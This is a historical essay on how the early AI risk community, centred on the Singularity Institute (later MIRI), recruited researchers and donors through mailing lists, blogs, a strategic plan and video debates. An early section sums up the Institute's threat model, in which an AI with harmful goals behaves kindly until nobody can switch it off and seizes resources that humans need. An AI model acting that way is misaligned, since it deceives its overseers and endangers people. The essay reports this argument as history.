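# Recruitment, fiction and outreach in the early AI risk community

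## What the Singularity Institute needed people for

The early AI risk community was a loose group of people, in touch mostly over the internet, who believed that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity and that work to prevent this should begin long before anyone knew how to build such AI. Between about 2000 and 2013 they looked for people to do this work, fund it or at least take it seriously. They tried mailing lists, blogs, live-in fellowships, local meetups, a Harry Potter fan fiction serial, rationality camps and academic papers. Their main organisation was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded it on 27 July 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013, according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline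 of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

### The danger as the Institute saw it

The argument goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1965 that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter. The improved machine would find and make further improvements, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Later writers called it the Singularity, which gave the Institute its name.

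Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) explained in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short statement of the Institute's case, that such a machine could be deadly without being hostile. Pursuing almost any goal takes resources, some of which people need to stay alive. A machine might take all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy for its own goal, and humanity would die as a side effect. Good behaviour early on would prove little, because a machine with harmful goals would have a reason to act kindly until nobody could switch it off.

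Each improvement makes the machine better at finding the next one, but the easiest improvements come first, so returns may diminish. Yudkowsky and colleagues admitted that the rate of improvement was hard to estimate, but they expected it to be high. They thought that the missing ingredient was software. If so, by the time someone wrote the right program, there could be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it, and researchers and governments would have no time to work out safety measures afterwards. They were much less sure when human-level AI would arrive, and thought nobody could confidently predict that it would come within a few decades or rule that out.

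The Institute's remedy was Friendly AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to mean simply benevolent. By 2010, he and his colleagues had added the requirement that an AI's benevolent motivations stay stable while it rewrites itself. They illustrated this stability with Gandhi, who does not want to kill people and would therefore refuse a pill that made him want to. An AI should keep most goals in the same way, provided that it can correctly predict what a change to its own code will do. It might have to make a million such changes in a row without one catastrophic mistake. Choosing its goals was also difficult, since human values are complicated and people cannot identify them by introspection. A worldwide ban on AI looked hard to enforce, given how much an AI could offer whoever built it. That left theoretical research, and the Institute considered itself too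 small to do all of it.

### Why nobody else supplied the researchers

From 2000 to 2006, the Institute's stated mission was to create a Friendly, self-improving AI, and it wanted a small team of exceptional programmers to build it. Emerson (2004) reported to supporters in *The SIAI Voice* that the team had two confirmed members in May 2004, one of them Yudkowsky. In 2007, according to Timelines, the Institute added fostering a research community to its mission. This required more people, and more kinds of people.

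The Institute's standard for recruits stayed very high. Luke Muehlhauser became executive director in November 2011 and answered questions from the public a few weeks later in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*. Somebody asked what the Institute would do with a volunteer as capable as Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Muehlhauser replied that Tao was exactly the kind of person it needed, and listed problems for him. One was how an agent can make good decisions when it can edit its own source code, including the part that makes decisions. Another was how an AI can keep the same goals while its basic picture of the world changes.

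Muehlhauser asked for clear thinking as well as mathematical talent. Researchers usually learn from failed experiments, but nobody can run an intelligence explosion as an experiment. He concluded that people working on the problem had to get the answer right in advance, by argument alone, and so had to be unusually free of common errors in thinking. The community called this rationality, which it defined as the skill of forming accurate beliefs and choosing actions that serve one's goals, and it believed people could learn it.

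No university department trained people for this work and hardly any employer paid for it. In its *Strategic Plan* (2011), the Singularity Institute described itself as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Its closest ally, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, studied many other risks as well. An academic who took up Friendly AI would have had to publish on it, and Muehlhauser listed several problems with that: journals took between four months and two years, revisions took dozens of hours after the thinking was done, and reviewers disliked ideas that sounded weird. The Institute did not ask for a doctorate and preferred blog posts and working papers. Muehlhauser estimated that the conceptual work was finished for 30 to 40 papers that still had to be written up.

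Publishing informally saved the Institute time, but it also cut the Institute off from professors who might have sent it students. In November 2011 a reader who signed as "quartz" asked, in a LessWrong comment that opens *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor ...*, how the Institute could hope to find candidates through professors when essentially no academic believed that it did high-quality research. Holden Karnofsky (2011), of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had raised much the same doubt in a conversation with the Institute's staff that February. He accepted many of their premises, but the people he thought best placed to judge the arguments mostly ignored them or disagreed, and he wanted to see achievements such as patents, publications or commercial products. The staff said that they were trying to publish more, but they were wary of patents and products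 because knowledge useful for building general AI might help somebody build an unsafe one first. They named as impressive supporters Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who had both made their names in the technology business rather than in AI research.

The Institute could pay very few people. By the staff's rough figures, it had four full-time employees on salaries from about $36,000 to $80,000 and spent about $500,000 a year. It had taken in between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year. Thiel gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half of the total, so the Institute needed more donors almost as badly as it needed mathematicians.

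### From a research problem to a blog

Yudkowsky saw recruitment as part of his job from early on. In his November 2002 appeal for money to continue his research fellowship, *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, he counted building a "Singularity movement" among the first steps already under way. He had no academic position to build it from. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, the science writer John Horgan noted that Yudkowsky never attended college and found in his writing both the charm and the arrogance of the self-taught.

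The early attempts to bring people in went slowly. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's memoir of the mailing lists of around 2000, recalls that Yudkowsky's arguments convinced many list members, including the writer, that advanced AI would be dangerous by default. It then became clear that they were "all too stupid to help". The writer believes they were intelligent enough but lacked good habits of thought. This is one person's memory, written some twenty years later, but it agrees with what Yudkowsky did next.

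Yudkowsky began to teach through Overcoming Bias, a blog about how human judgement goes wrong, which the economist Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Yudkowsky became one of its main writers, and his posts grew into the Sequences, a very long series of essays on subjects including probability, cognitive bias and decision-making, which he completed in April 2009. In February 2009 he opened LessWrong, a community blog that started with his old posts and let readers write their own. The people who gathered around the two blogs became known as the rationalist community. The final part of the Sequences, *The Craft and the Community*, was about that community and amounted to a list of tasks and warnings for anyone who wanted to build one.

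Yudkowsky was open about the motive. In *Rationality*, a 2009 essay arguing that many causes would gain from clearer thinking, he wrote that after years of bogging down he had "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". He reasoned that people who think in the usual way will not see why an improbable-sounding catastrophe deserves their money or their career, but that if a large number of them learned to think better about everything, some would come to see it. He expected many of the rationalists he produced to take their skills to other causes, such as atheism or the legalisation of marijuana, and said this was fine. He also advised supporters of any cause to keep quiet about it while they taught rationality, "even though it is the best cause ever".

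This was an indirect way to find mathematicians. When asked what he would do with $100 million, Muehlhauser described a direct approach. He would argue the case in person to each of the world's top mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and formal philosophers, and offer those he convinced enough money to come. The Institute had far less money than that, but a blog cost little and interested readers could find it on their own.

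### The strategic plan of August 2011

The clearest written version of this recruiting logic is the plan the Institute published on 26 August 2011. Muehlhauser, then an intern, had spent more than a hundred hours working on it with everyone in the organisation, and the board ratified it. A note on the announcement page, MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), marks the plan as obsolete and refers readers to the priorities for 2013.

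In the plan, the Singularity Institute set itself three strategies: to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory, to mobilise people and other resources, and to run itself better. It wanted researchers to work on the theory, donors to pay them, and a sympathetic wider public. It looked for all three in the rationality community, which it called a "critical source of funding and talent". It proposed to recruit supporters through LessWrong, and hoped that readers would work on research problems together there, as they had already done with decision theory. It also wanted to encourage critical thinking among the general public, explaining that it needed "a larger community of critical thinkers for use in recruiting, project implementation, and fundraising".

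LessWrong had over 100,000 unique visitors a month. Local chapters met in London, New York, Paris, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Washington and over 20 other places. The Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference, drew about 1,000 people.

The Institute also planned to look for researchers outside its own circle. Staff would visit universities, get to know professors who taught relevant courses, and ask those with many suitable students to draw attention to the key ideas. They would also go to the Mathematical Olympiad and to TopCoder, a programming competition. The most ambitious proposal was a two-week summer programme for young people who had qualified for the training programmes of the United States mathematics or computing olympiads, or who had comparable results, such as a top-50 place in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for undergraduates. Participants would learn some decision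 theory and anthropics (reasoning from the fact of one's own existence) and then try some research. The Institute hoped that they would produce useful work and that one or two might become colleagues.

The Institute divided its plans for expansion into those it could carry out on its existing income and those that required a lasting $500,000 increase in fundraising. The first group included four to eight more research associates (outside researchers who worked on its problems without joining the staff), a larger volunteer programme, and the completion of Yudkowsky's books on rationality. The second included the olympiad programme, two more full-time researchers, large prizes for solved problems, and visits by professors on sabbatical. The staff had told Karnofsky in February that the Institute spent about $500,000 a year, so the increase meant roughly doubling the organisation. Until it raised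 the money, the Institute would have to rely on the blog and its community to find many of the people it needed.

Readers responded to *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011) in the comments on LessWrong. One had given $500 in January, had been put off by the GiveWell interviews, and now gave another $500 because of the plan. Another doubted that prizes would work, since people who like hard problems care more about the problem than the cash, and the hard part was stating the problems precisely enough for anyone to work on them. A third objected to combining rationality training with work on AI risk, because most people the Institute taught to think better would never do anything connected with AI, while donors expected their money to go to AI. This reader added that many atheists and sceptics thought the Singularity a fringe belief, so linking it to rationality was more likely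 to harm the reputation of rationality than to help that of AI risk. The Institute partly agreed, and already intended to hand its rationality training, which that year included two camps, to a separate organisation, but it kept LessWrong as a recruiting ground.

### Reach, retention and counterfactual effect

A figure like 100,000 visitors a month measures reach, the number of people a channel put in contact with the ideas. It counts someone who read half a post on cognitive bias and left the same as a future employee. Organisations tend to report reach because it is the easiest thing to measure.

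How well LessWrong retained people depends on what they stayed for. Yudkowsky himself had said that many rationalists would not care about his project, so LessWrong could keep a reader for ten years without gaining the Institute a researcher or a dollar. There was some early evidence of the retention the Institute wanted. In its account of 2009, which Timelines quotes, the Institute called LessWrong "a key venue for SIAI recruitment" and wrote, without giving a number, that many participants in its new Visiting Fellows Program had first discovered the Institute there.

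Measuring a channel's counterfactual effect requires knowing how many of the people who stayed would have come anyway, by another route or a few years later. Muehlhauser's history shows how hard this is to settle even for one person. He was already very interested in rationality before he found LessWrong. Living in Los Angeles, he assumed he was not special enough to apply even as an unpaid visiting fellow, until Louie Helm, a volunteer, called him on Skype and talked him into it. Within nine months of that first contact he was running the Institute. If a survey had asked where he first heard of it, he might have named the blog, yet without the call he might never have applied. The memoirist of the mailing lists, by contrast, read the Sequences eagerly but had been discussing dangerous AI with Yudkowsky for years before either blog existed. LessWrong may have kept this reader involved after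 others had already introduced them to the subject.

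## Mailing lists and calls for programmers, 1996 to 2006

Yudkowsky looked for his first allies on the extropians mailing list, which the Extropy Institute started in the 1990s. The institute's members hoped that technology would free people from limits such as ageing and death. Yudkowsky already had a cause to recruit for, since the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" to November 1996.

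### The extropians list

*An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, written by the maker of a searchable archive, reports that about 2,000 people sent some 130,000 messages to the list over roughly eight years, an average of more than forty a day. They discussed AI, Mars, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), nanotechnology, morality and politics. The best-known members included Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research; Eric Drexler, who had made nanotechnology famous; the economist Robin Hanson; and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute. Julian Assange, later of WikiLeaks, was also a member.

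Ordinary members found the lists in different ways. In his memoir, *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, Gordon Worley guesses that he came in the late 1990s from something on Slashdot, a technology news site, and is "pretty sure nanobots or cryonics were involved". A writer and game designer who signed as C.J. followed a link from a sceptics' website. In Mecsepbeef (2000), *New Member Intro & Mailing List Approval Procedure*, C.J. told the list that science and technology, not religion, were the true sources of meaning and hope. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect who worked on internet routers, returned in July 2001 after a few years away. In Clemmensen (2001), *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen*, he stood by his 1996 prediction that the Singularity would come by 2006, and noted that members were still discussing many of the old themes.

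The list was therefore a good place to find people who would listen to an argument about superhuman machines. But Yudkowsky wanted people who would do something about them, and a discussion that did not keep going back over the basics.

### Shock levels

He separated the advanced discussion from the general one based on a scale of "shock levels", which ranks future technologies by how startling they are. A person's own level is the highest one they can consider calmly. Exploring the galaxy belonged to level two, and the Singularity to level four, the top of the scale. As Worley remembers the argument, most people cannot think coherently about a technology too many levels above what they already know. Someone who is still amazed by level four will want to discuss whether it could happen at all, and members who settled that question years ago will have to go through it again. On a list for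 people already at level four, they could move on to later questions.

Members soon misread the scale. In October 2000, one suggested that New Age believers also scored high and lacked only critical thinking. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, put them at about minus three because pyramids could still impress them. He explained that the scale was supposed to show what no longer shocked a person, but that just about everyone used it to describe what fascinated them. Neither interpretation measured how well a person could reason.

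Yudkowsky and his allies also used the scale to plan publicity. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, called it a key tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate design of ideas so that they spread. The institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* suggested softening the wording of level-four ideas for newcomers. Yudkowsky's rule was to give an audience enough future shock to feel, but not so much that it "runs screaming into the night". Anders Sandberg, another extropian, quoted the rule with approval in *Re: Memetics: The 10 Suggestions* (2000) and complained that far too many fellow enthusiasts ignored it.

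In the same discussion, members disagreed about whom to reach. A professional writer warned that most readers smirk and turn the page when they see list members' assumptions stated plainly. In a reply, another member asked whether those readers were people he cared about or people he would rather leave uninformed. Losing most readers mattered little if only a few exceptional minds could help, but it mattered more for a movement that also needed money and public sympathy.

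### The Singularitarian list of 1999

Yudkowsky's strict approach to recruitment predates his fear of AI. He first tried a narrower mailing list in April 1999. Its intended members, whom he called Singularitarians, aimed to bring about the Singularity as fast as possible, and safety was not part of that aim. In a later essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he recalled having once believed that if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity, the result would be too smart to go wrong.

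In the announcement, *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) made three complaints about the extropians list: members rarely discussed what to do now, no one talking had the resources to do anything, and there were too many low-quality posts. He wanted a list that could hold the attention of internet tycoons, science-fiction authors and AI researchers who had only a slight interest in the subject. He hoped that poor enthusiasts would learn some pragmatism from the tycoons and pass on some of their own dedication.

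Everyone had to apply. Applicants whom Yudkowsky did not know could send him their intended first post, or a link showing why he should want them to join. Those who sent neither had to say how long they had known about the Singularity, which projects interested them, what skills or resources they would bring, where he could read their writing, and which known Singularitarians or extropians would vouch for them. He expected the first weeks to decide whether the list succeeded. His "nightmare scenario" was that "a bunch of enthusiastic idiots" would post impractical proposals and argue with everything until the serious people left.

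He admitted the standards were not fair and said they followed supply and demand. The movement had many intelligent people but little money, so he expected to let in "any random millionaire" who might be interested, while people with nothing scarce to offer would face the strictest tests of intelligence, manners and practicality.

Most posts were meant to be announcements. Yudkowsky drew up subject-line tags for business proposals, requests for resources, publicity, votes and so on. A member could publish an opinion, another could respond, and the first could answer, but then the exchange had to stop. Anyone who wanted to continue could move to the extropians list or write a counter-article of equal quality and wait a week. One tag was for pointing out errors of reasoning in earlier posts, preferably by naming the fallacy. In the announcement, Yudkowsky promised to "actually enforce the topic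 rules" but also said that he would not do so strictly.

He excluded techniques for personal improvement, the question of whether a given future was desirable, and, with small exceptions, philosophy and ethics. Ten years later these were among the main subjects of LessWrong. He also refused to use the list to teach beginners about advanced technology or online manners, and would send them back to the extropians. His narrower list therefore depended on the open extropian list to supply its members and educate them.

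Fifteen months after the announcement, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute with two internet entrepreneurs, the kind of people he had designed the list to attract. The timing suggests that he was right about what the movement lacked, though it does not show that he found them through the list.

### SL4 and its chat room

The first message on SL4, short for Shock Level Four, went out on 6 February 2000, about five months before the Institute existed. Its members discussed superintelligent AI, existential risks (human extinction or the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future) and other extreme possibilities. Worley most remembers the question of whether advanced AI would be dangerous by default, and he notes that some members never accepted Yudkowsky's view that it would be.

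Yudkowsky moderated SL4 more tightly than the extropians were used to. His invitation to its first live chat, Yudkowsky (2002), *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list, where advanced topics took priority over repeating the basics. He had not decided whether live conversation would need the same control. The Extropy Institute lent the server, so the SL4 community still relied on the extropians two years after leaving them.

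SL4's chat room was friendlier than its mailing list, and it let members who still lived far apart talk in real time. On the chat page, the organisers encouraged small talk, called the room "sometimes newbie-friendly", and reported that a dozen or more people were always there. They warned that a helpful stranger might have come from another room and know nothing about the Singularity. Many of the same people also used the extropian and life-extension rooms. Worley found the chat a lot of fun and "a huge time suck".

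The mailing list grew quieter after a couple of years as discussion moved to the chat room, which faded too after Yudkowsky stopped coming. People kept posting to SL4 for years. In October 2009, a member discussing the design of a friendly AI agreed that a lot of talk had to come first but could not promise to read everything before responding (quoted in Mahoney (2009), *Re: to-do list for strong, nice AI*). In March 2011, a subscriber proposed formally closing the list, noting that LessWrong was roughly a thousand times as active.

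### The call for programmers

Yudkowsky also needed programmers to write what he called a seed AI, a program designed to improve itself, from which a much more capable one can grow. In June 1999 a list member asked whether he had begun building the AI he had described in an online design document. He replied, in Yudkowsky (1999), *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, that building it was his life's goal, but that he first had to make sure there was an internet able to run it and a programming community able to code it.

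Yudkowsky later added a note to his strategy document, *The Plan to Singularity*, explaining that a better understanding of seed AI might make it possible to build one with fewer resources than he had thought. If so, the quality of each programmer mattered more than the size of the community. He kept the older strategies as a fallback.

The Institute set out its requirements in "So You Want to Be a Seed AI Programmer", which the blog post *Yudkowsky and MIRI* quotes at some length. Yudkowsky expected that some tasks could be separated from the deep problems of AI and done by any good programmer. Depending on how many such tasks there were, he might have "a limited number of slots for nongeniuses", and he expected tight competition for them. He asked these applicants for programming ability, experience and steady output, probably in Java, and thought some cognitive science would help. He was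 tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", but joked that he would not hold it against an applicant forever. LessWrong readers were still quoting these lines unhappily years later.

The lists attracted a different kind of volunteer. In 2001 Leonardo Gonzalez offered to work on open-source AI full time (Gonzalez, *full-time open-source AI volunteer*). He compared programming languages, shared links he had found that night, and cheerfully admitted that he would begin by studying. He had time and goodwill, but he would have needed years of teaching that nobody at the Institute was offering.

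Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, doubted that a small elite team was the right goal. In his *SIAI critique*, he argued that wealthy organisations would learn of any breakthrough, buy it or commission it, and run the most powerful AIs on computers costing billions of dollars. He thought governments would have to regulate those organisations, and cited a discussion on SL4 as evidence that people working towards the Singularity might resist regulation. On this view, the Institute needed political allies at least as much as brilliant programmers, and it could not recruit those allies through its advertisement. By December 2026 the strongest AI systems came from very large companies, as Hibbard had expected.

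### Why the members could not help

Worley judged that the members of the early 2000s reasoned too badly to help, which partly explains why so many interested people produced so little. By then Yudkowsky had become absorbed in research on systematic errors of judgement and in Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for how much a piece of evidence should change one's confidence in a belief. When Worley failed at some basic reasoning of this kind in one exchange, Yudkowsky grew so frustrated that he wrote a guide to the theorem.

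The guide was a small change of method. On the 1999 list, Yudkowsky would have sent a member who could not follow the argument back to the extropians. In the guide, he taught the missing skill from the beginning, in a form that strangers could also read. He later did the same on a much larger scale in the Sequences, which anyone could read without applying. Yudkowsky had been saying that humanity would not fund projects to enhance human abilities in time, and a commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* realised that the blog was Yudkowsky's own enhancement project.

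The diagnosis may have been incomplete. The members measured themselves by Yudkowsky's standard, and he had not yet divided the problem into pieces that other people could work on. A good mathematician with sound habits of thought might also have found little to do on SL4 in 2002. Teaching also worked less well than Yudkowsky had hoped. When Worley met the rationalists in person in Berkeley, years after the essays began, he was surprised by how many of them said the right things and still reasoned badly.

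### What strict filtering gained and lost

Yudkowsky never stopped believing in firm moderation. In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, he wrote that he had often run the server himself and usually supported moderators, even those who opposed him in a community's internal politics. Anyone who disliked a forum's rules could leave for another. This is a reasonable defence of SL4, since the extropians list remained open to those who found SL4 too strict. SL4's filter also protected the time of the few people who already understood the problem, which the Institute could not replace. It let them spend years on a question that members of a general forum would have kept reopening.

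SL4 did poorly as a way to build a team. After four years, the Institute's programming team was still only Yudkowsky and one other person. This was partly because the Institute could hardly have paid many more people, but the filters also selected for the wrong things. They favored people who stayed calm in the face of strange ideas, which is different from reasoning well, and they gave an applicant with a friend on the extropians list an advantage over an equally able stranger. If Yudkowsky had removed everyone who stumbled over probability, he would have lost Worley and the argument that led to the guide.

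Worley stayed for more than twenty years. He moved to Berkeley, lived in a group house with Michael Anissimov, another SL4 veteran, and eventually published his own ideas on AI safety, which he places outside the mainstream of research. Hibbard, the critic, also kept working on the subject, though neither he nor Worley fits the description of a seed AI programmer. In *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, Hibbard lists an invited talk on AI safety in 2020 and a joint paper on measuring machine intelligence in 2021.

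The open list has lasted longer than the filtered one. After technical trouble, the extropians moved to a new platform, where discussion continues. The searchable archive, which includes the newer messages, holds 256,000 over twenty years. A commenter there, evidently the long-time member Adrian Tymes, who posted on the old list and moved with it, writes that some of them are still trying to build the future "to varying degrees of success". People who left early, or whose applications Yudkowsky refused, seldom write memoirs, so these accounts cannot show how many useful recruits the filters turned away. The open list also supplied contributors to the next project, Overcoming Bias. Of the 21 named on an early version of it, at least five had written to the extropians: Yudkowsky, Hanson, Bostrom, Sandberg and the programmer Hal Finney.

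## Online debates, videos and podcasts, 2007 to 2013

Following the arguments on SL4 or Overcoming Bias took a great deal of reading. Web video let Yudkowsky reach people who might spare only an hour. He mostly used Bloggingheads.tv, a site where two people talked about a subject of their choice. Before his own appearance there, Zimmer (2007) explained in *From blogger to blogginghead* that each speaker stared into a computer camera for an hour while talking to the other by phone. On Saturdays the speakers were two science writers, George Johnson and John Horgan.

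### The Bloggingheads dialogues

Horgan interviewed Yudkowsky on the site in 2008, and it went badly. Horgan later explained that he had assumed Yudkowsky was a follower of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who predicted dates for the Singularity by extrapolating the growth of computing power. Yudkowsky disagrees with Kurzweil on nearly every relevant point. He regards AI as a software problem and thinks hardware trends can't predict when it will be solved. He also thinks a good outcome will take hard work that the people in charge may have little reason to do. Horgan also compared belief in the Singularity to an apocalyptic religion. One reader of Overcoming Bias called Horgan a sloppy thinker but thought he had beaten Yudkowsky in the argument over the credibility of AI research.

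The charge of religion came up again in the next dialogue, with Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer. *Eliezer Yudkowsky's non-sequence posts on LessWrong*, a list compiled by riceissa, dates Yudkowsky's post about it to 1 November 2008. *It's like poetry, they rhyme* includes a transcript of the central exchange. Yudkowsky asked Lanier whether he would have lost or gained something if somebody turned up tomorrow and explained consciousness to him. Lanier called the question absurd. He did not think consciousness was a machine, though he could not say what it was, and he said that arguing with believers in AI was like arguing with a fundamentalist. Yudkowsky replied that if Lanier did not know how consciousness worked, he could not know that nobody would ever explain it, and that refusing to hear an explanation was the religious attitude.

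Horgan and Yudkowsky talked for almost 85 minutes. *A Thoughtful Discussion Regarding The Specter Of Artificial Intelligence* (2008), a blog post published the next day, listed their topics as consciousness, quarks, IQ tests, the "ideology" of AI research and Clippy, the animated paper clip in Microsoft's software. It did not list the danger of AI, which was Yudkowsky's reason for wanting an audience. The blogger thought everyone should watch, but found Yudkowsky "wildly optimistic" about when AI would arrive and then reprinted his own column about Kurzweil's forecasts. So even a friendly viewer grouped Yudkowsky with Kurzweil, as Horgan had.

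Some viewers followed Yudkowsky back to his blog. One wrote that they would now read it regularly. Another had always found AI and Singularity people off-putting, but became more sympathetic after seeing how poorly Lanier defended his position. A third, new to the blog, had expected to side with Lanier but grew annoyed by his circular reasoning. A dissenter thought Yudkowsky had lost and worried that nearly everyone else in the comments sided with him. People who commented on Yudkowsky's own blog were probably much friendlier to him than the average viewer. Elsewhere, *Future Salon speakers Jaron Lanier and Eliezer Yudkowsky square off* (2009) recommended the video partly as an example of awkward, nervous "nerd" laughter.

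According to riceissa's list, Yudkowsky posted about further dialogues with Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns to end ageing, on 13 December 2008; with the writer Will Wilkinson on 26 January 2009; with the astrophysicist Adam Frank, on religious experience, on 23 March 2009; and with Robert Greene on 16 November 2009. In June 2009 he asked LessWrong readers whom he should talk to next. That summer the site that hosted the dialogues also featured creationists, which outraged other contributors, and in September Yudkowsky wrote a post explaining why he was staying. One sceptic wondered in a blog comment why discussion of the Singularity on the site had not caused the same outrage.

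### A respected opponent

Yudkowsky's 2009 dialogue with Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist with a popular blog, best shows how useful an opponent could be to him. They talked mostly about the Singularity and the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of reality. Viewers understood Aaronson to expect human-level AI to take more than a thousand years, an estimate that is hard to defend in 2026. According to a LessWrong reader, he also objected to the idea of nine people building a Friendly AI in a basement, because science does not progress that way. This was a direct criticism of the small team the Institute had been trying to recruit.

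Aaronson's *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky* linked to the video and received 96 comments. Vladimir Levin, an early commenter, called Yudkowsky "a tool", complained that Yudkowsky was pushy about questions nobody could settle, and said he could almost sympathise with whoever had bullied Yudkowsky at school. Aaronson asked Levin to avoid insults. He wrote that it would be sensible for anyone who really believed the Singularity was near, and that people could still influence how it went, to be obsessed with it. Yudkowsky's tone sometimes bothered Aaronson too, but he would not ignore what someone said just because they reminded him of a know-it-all child. He added that he and Levin would sound just as exasperated if they had to explain evolution to a creationist.

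Levin apologised for his harshness, then asked what an early sign of the Singularity would be, suggesting a car that could drive itself downtown in rush hour and park. Yudkowsky could hardly have got this hearing by himself. Levin listened because the request came from Aaronson, whose judgement he already trusted and who plainly did not share Yudkowsky's conclusions. Aaronson later did Yudkowsky another favour by inviting him to speak at MIT. In *Three things that I should've gotten around to years ago*, Aaronson called the talk the most important of his three announcements.

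An opponent could also spend the whole hour on a different subject. In 2010 Yudkowsky talked to Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher and former biologist well known among sceptics. Yudkowsky argued that a machine that can solve a broad enough range of problems is intelligent, whatever it is made of. Pigliucci kept returning to consciousness and to the point that a computer simulation of photosynthesis makes no sugar. LessWrong readers found this painful to watch, because the comparison may be relevant to whether a machine feels anything but not to whether it can outwit people. One of them was still pleased, because Pigliucci had enjoyed himself and his blog had begun linking to LessWrong.

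### What viewers did next

Viewers who became interested after watching a dialogue had no obvious place to learn more. In the comments on the Lanier video, one reader asked whether Yudkowsky had considered that energy shortages or a nuclear war might stop AI research first. The reader was searching the blog's posts on "future" and "disaster" and asked where to look. Someone quickly replied with a paper, but the reader was too tipsy to finish it that night and, on reflection, was more concerned with planning a benevolent agrarian revolution. The blog had hundreds of essays by then but no short page that explained to newcomers what the problem was and how to help.

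The existing readers were not very interested in the videos. In riceissa's list, readers' votes gave the five posts announcing the dialogues with Lanier, de Grey, Wilkinson, Frank and Greene scores between 2 and 14. "You Only Live Twice", an essay on cryonics that Yudkowsky published the day before the de Grey post, scored 92. A post that only links to a video usually gets fewer votes than an essay, and the voters were not the strangers the videos were meant to reach. But regular readers tended to prefer text. When a volunteer typed out one of the community's later videos, a reader was grateful because "I hate watching video".

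Volunteers eventually transcribed two of the dialogues as well. In January, MIRI's *New Transcript* (2013) thanked Ethan Dickinson and Patrick Stevens for their work on the Pigliucci conversation. A second *New Transcript* (2013), on 29 May, thanked Dickinson, Rick Schwall and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, for the Aaronson conversation, and invited readers to join them through a website for volunteers. Transcribing a video was a small job that a newcomer could do right away, and the Institute had offered few such jobs in the days of SL4.

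### The dispute with Robin Hanson

Horgan and Lanier doubted the whole subject. Robin Hanson agreed with Yudkowsky that machines would probably transform the world, but disagreed about how. They debated this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog Hanson had started, and Yudkowsky published most of his posts between mid-November and mid-December. The central question was whether one AI could go from modest ability to overwhelming power very quickly, which the participants called "FOOM". Dai and Crowley, in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, add that they also argued about whether anyone needed a theory of Friendliness.

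Yudkowsky began with the origin of human intelligence. Evolution improved brains slowly, through a process the brains could not change, yet fairly small changes to an ape's brain produced a species that took over the planet. He argued that an AI could improve itself directly, as in Good's intelligence explosion, and might outgrow the rest of the world before anyone else caught up.

He later gave Horgan a compact version, in which an improvement of size δ makes the AI clever enough to find another of size kδ, which leads to one of size k²δ, and so on. If k stays at one half, the gains shrink toward zero and never total more than 2δ. If k stays at 2, the tenth further improvement has size 1,024δ. Nobody can measure k in advance, so Yudkowsky looked for indirect evidence. Progress in computer chess did not slow at the human level, though one might expect it to if human ability were near a natural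 limit. Our ancestors also became far more capable than chimpanzees without needing exponentially larger brains.

Hanson began with the history of economic growth. Farming and industry each made the economy grow much faster, but no single village or factory took over the world, because useful inventions spread through trade and copying. He expected AI to develop in the same way. He thought intelligence consists of a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which one team is unlikely to discover entirely or keep to itself. He also thought the first human-level machines might well be emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. Since emulations would be cheap to copy, he expected them to disrupt the labour market and the economy very quickly, but to have many owners.

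Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree less about k than they seem to. Hanson could accept that improvement feeds on itself, and even that k is above one, as long as this is true of the whole economy and not of a single project. They disagree mainly about how much an AI can produce on its own of what it needs to improve itself. Yudkowsky's evidence from brains is weaker on this point, because people owe much of their power to what they learn from one another. That supports Hanson's view that progress is shared among many minds.

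The answer affected whom the Institute should recruit. Yudkowsky's view implied that a few exceptional people working on an AI's goals could decide the future, which would justify the Institute's search for them. On Hanson's view, economists, lawyers and policymakers had at least as much to contribute, and a small team would have little influence over the outcome.

In June 2011 the two men debated the same question in person at Jane Street Capital, a New York trading firm. The audience was promising for the Institute because trading firms employ many people who are good at mathematics and pay them well enough to donate. The live debate was also much easier to follow than the original posts, most of which assumed the reader had read the earlier ones.

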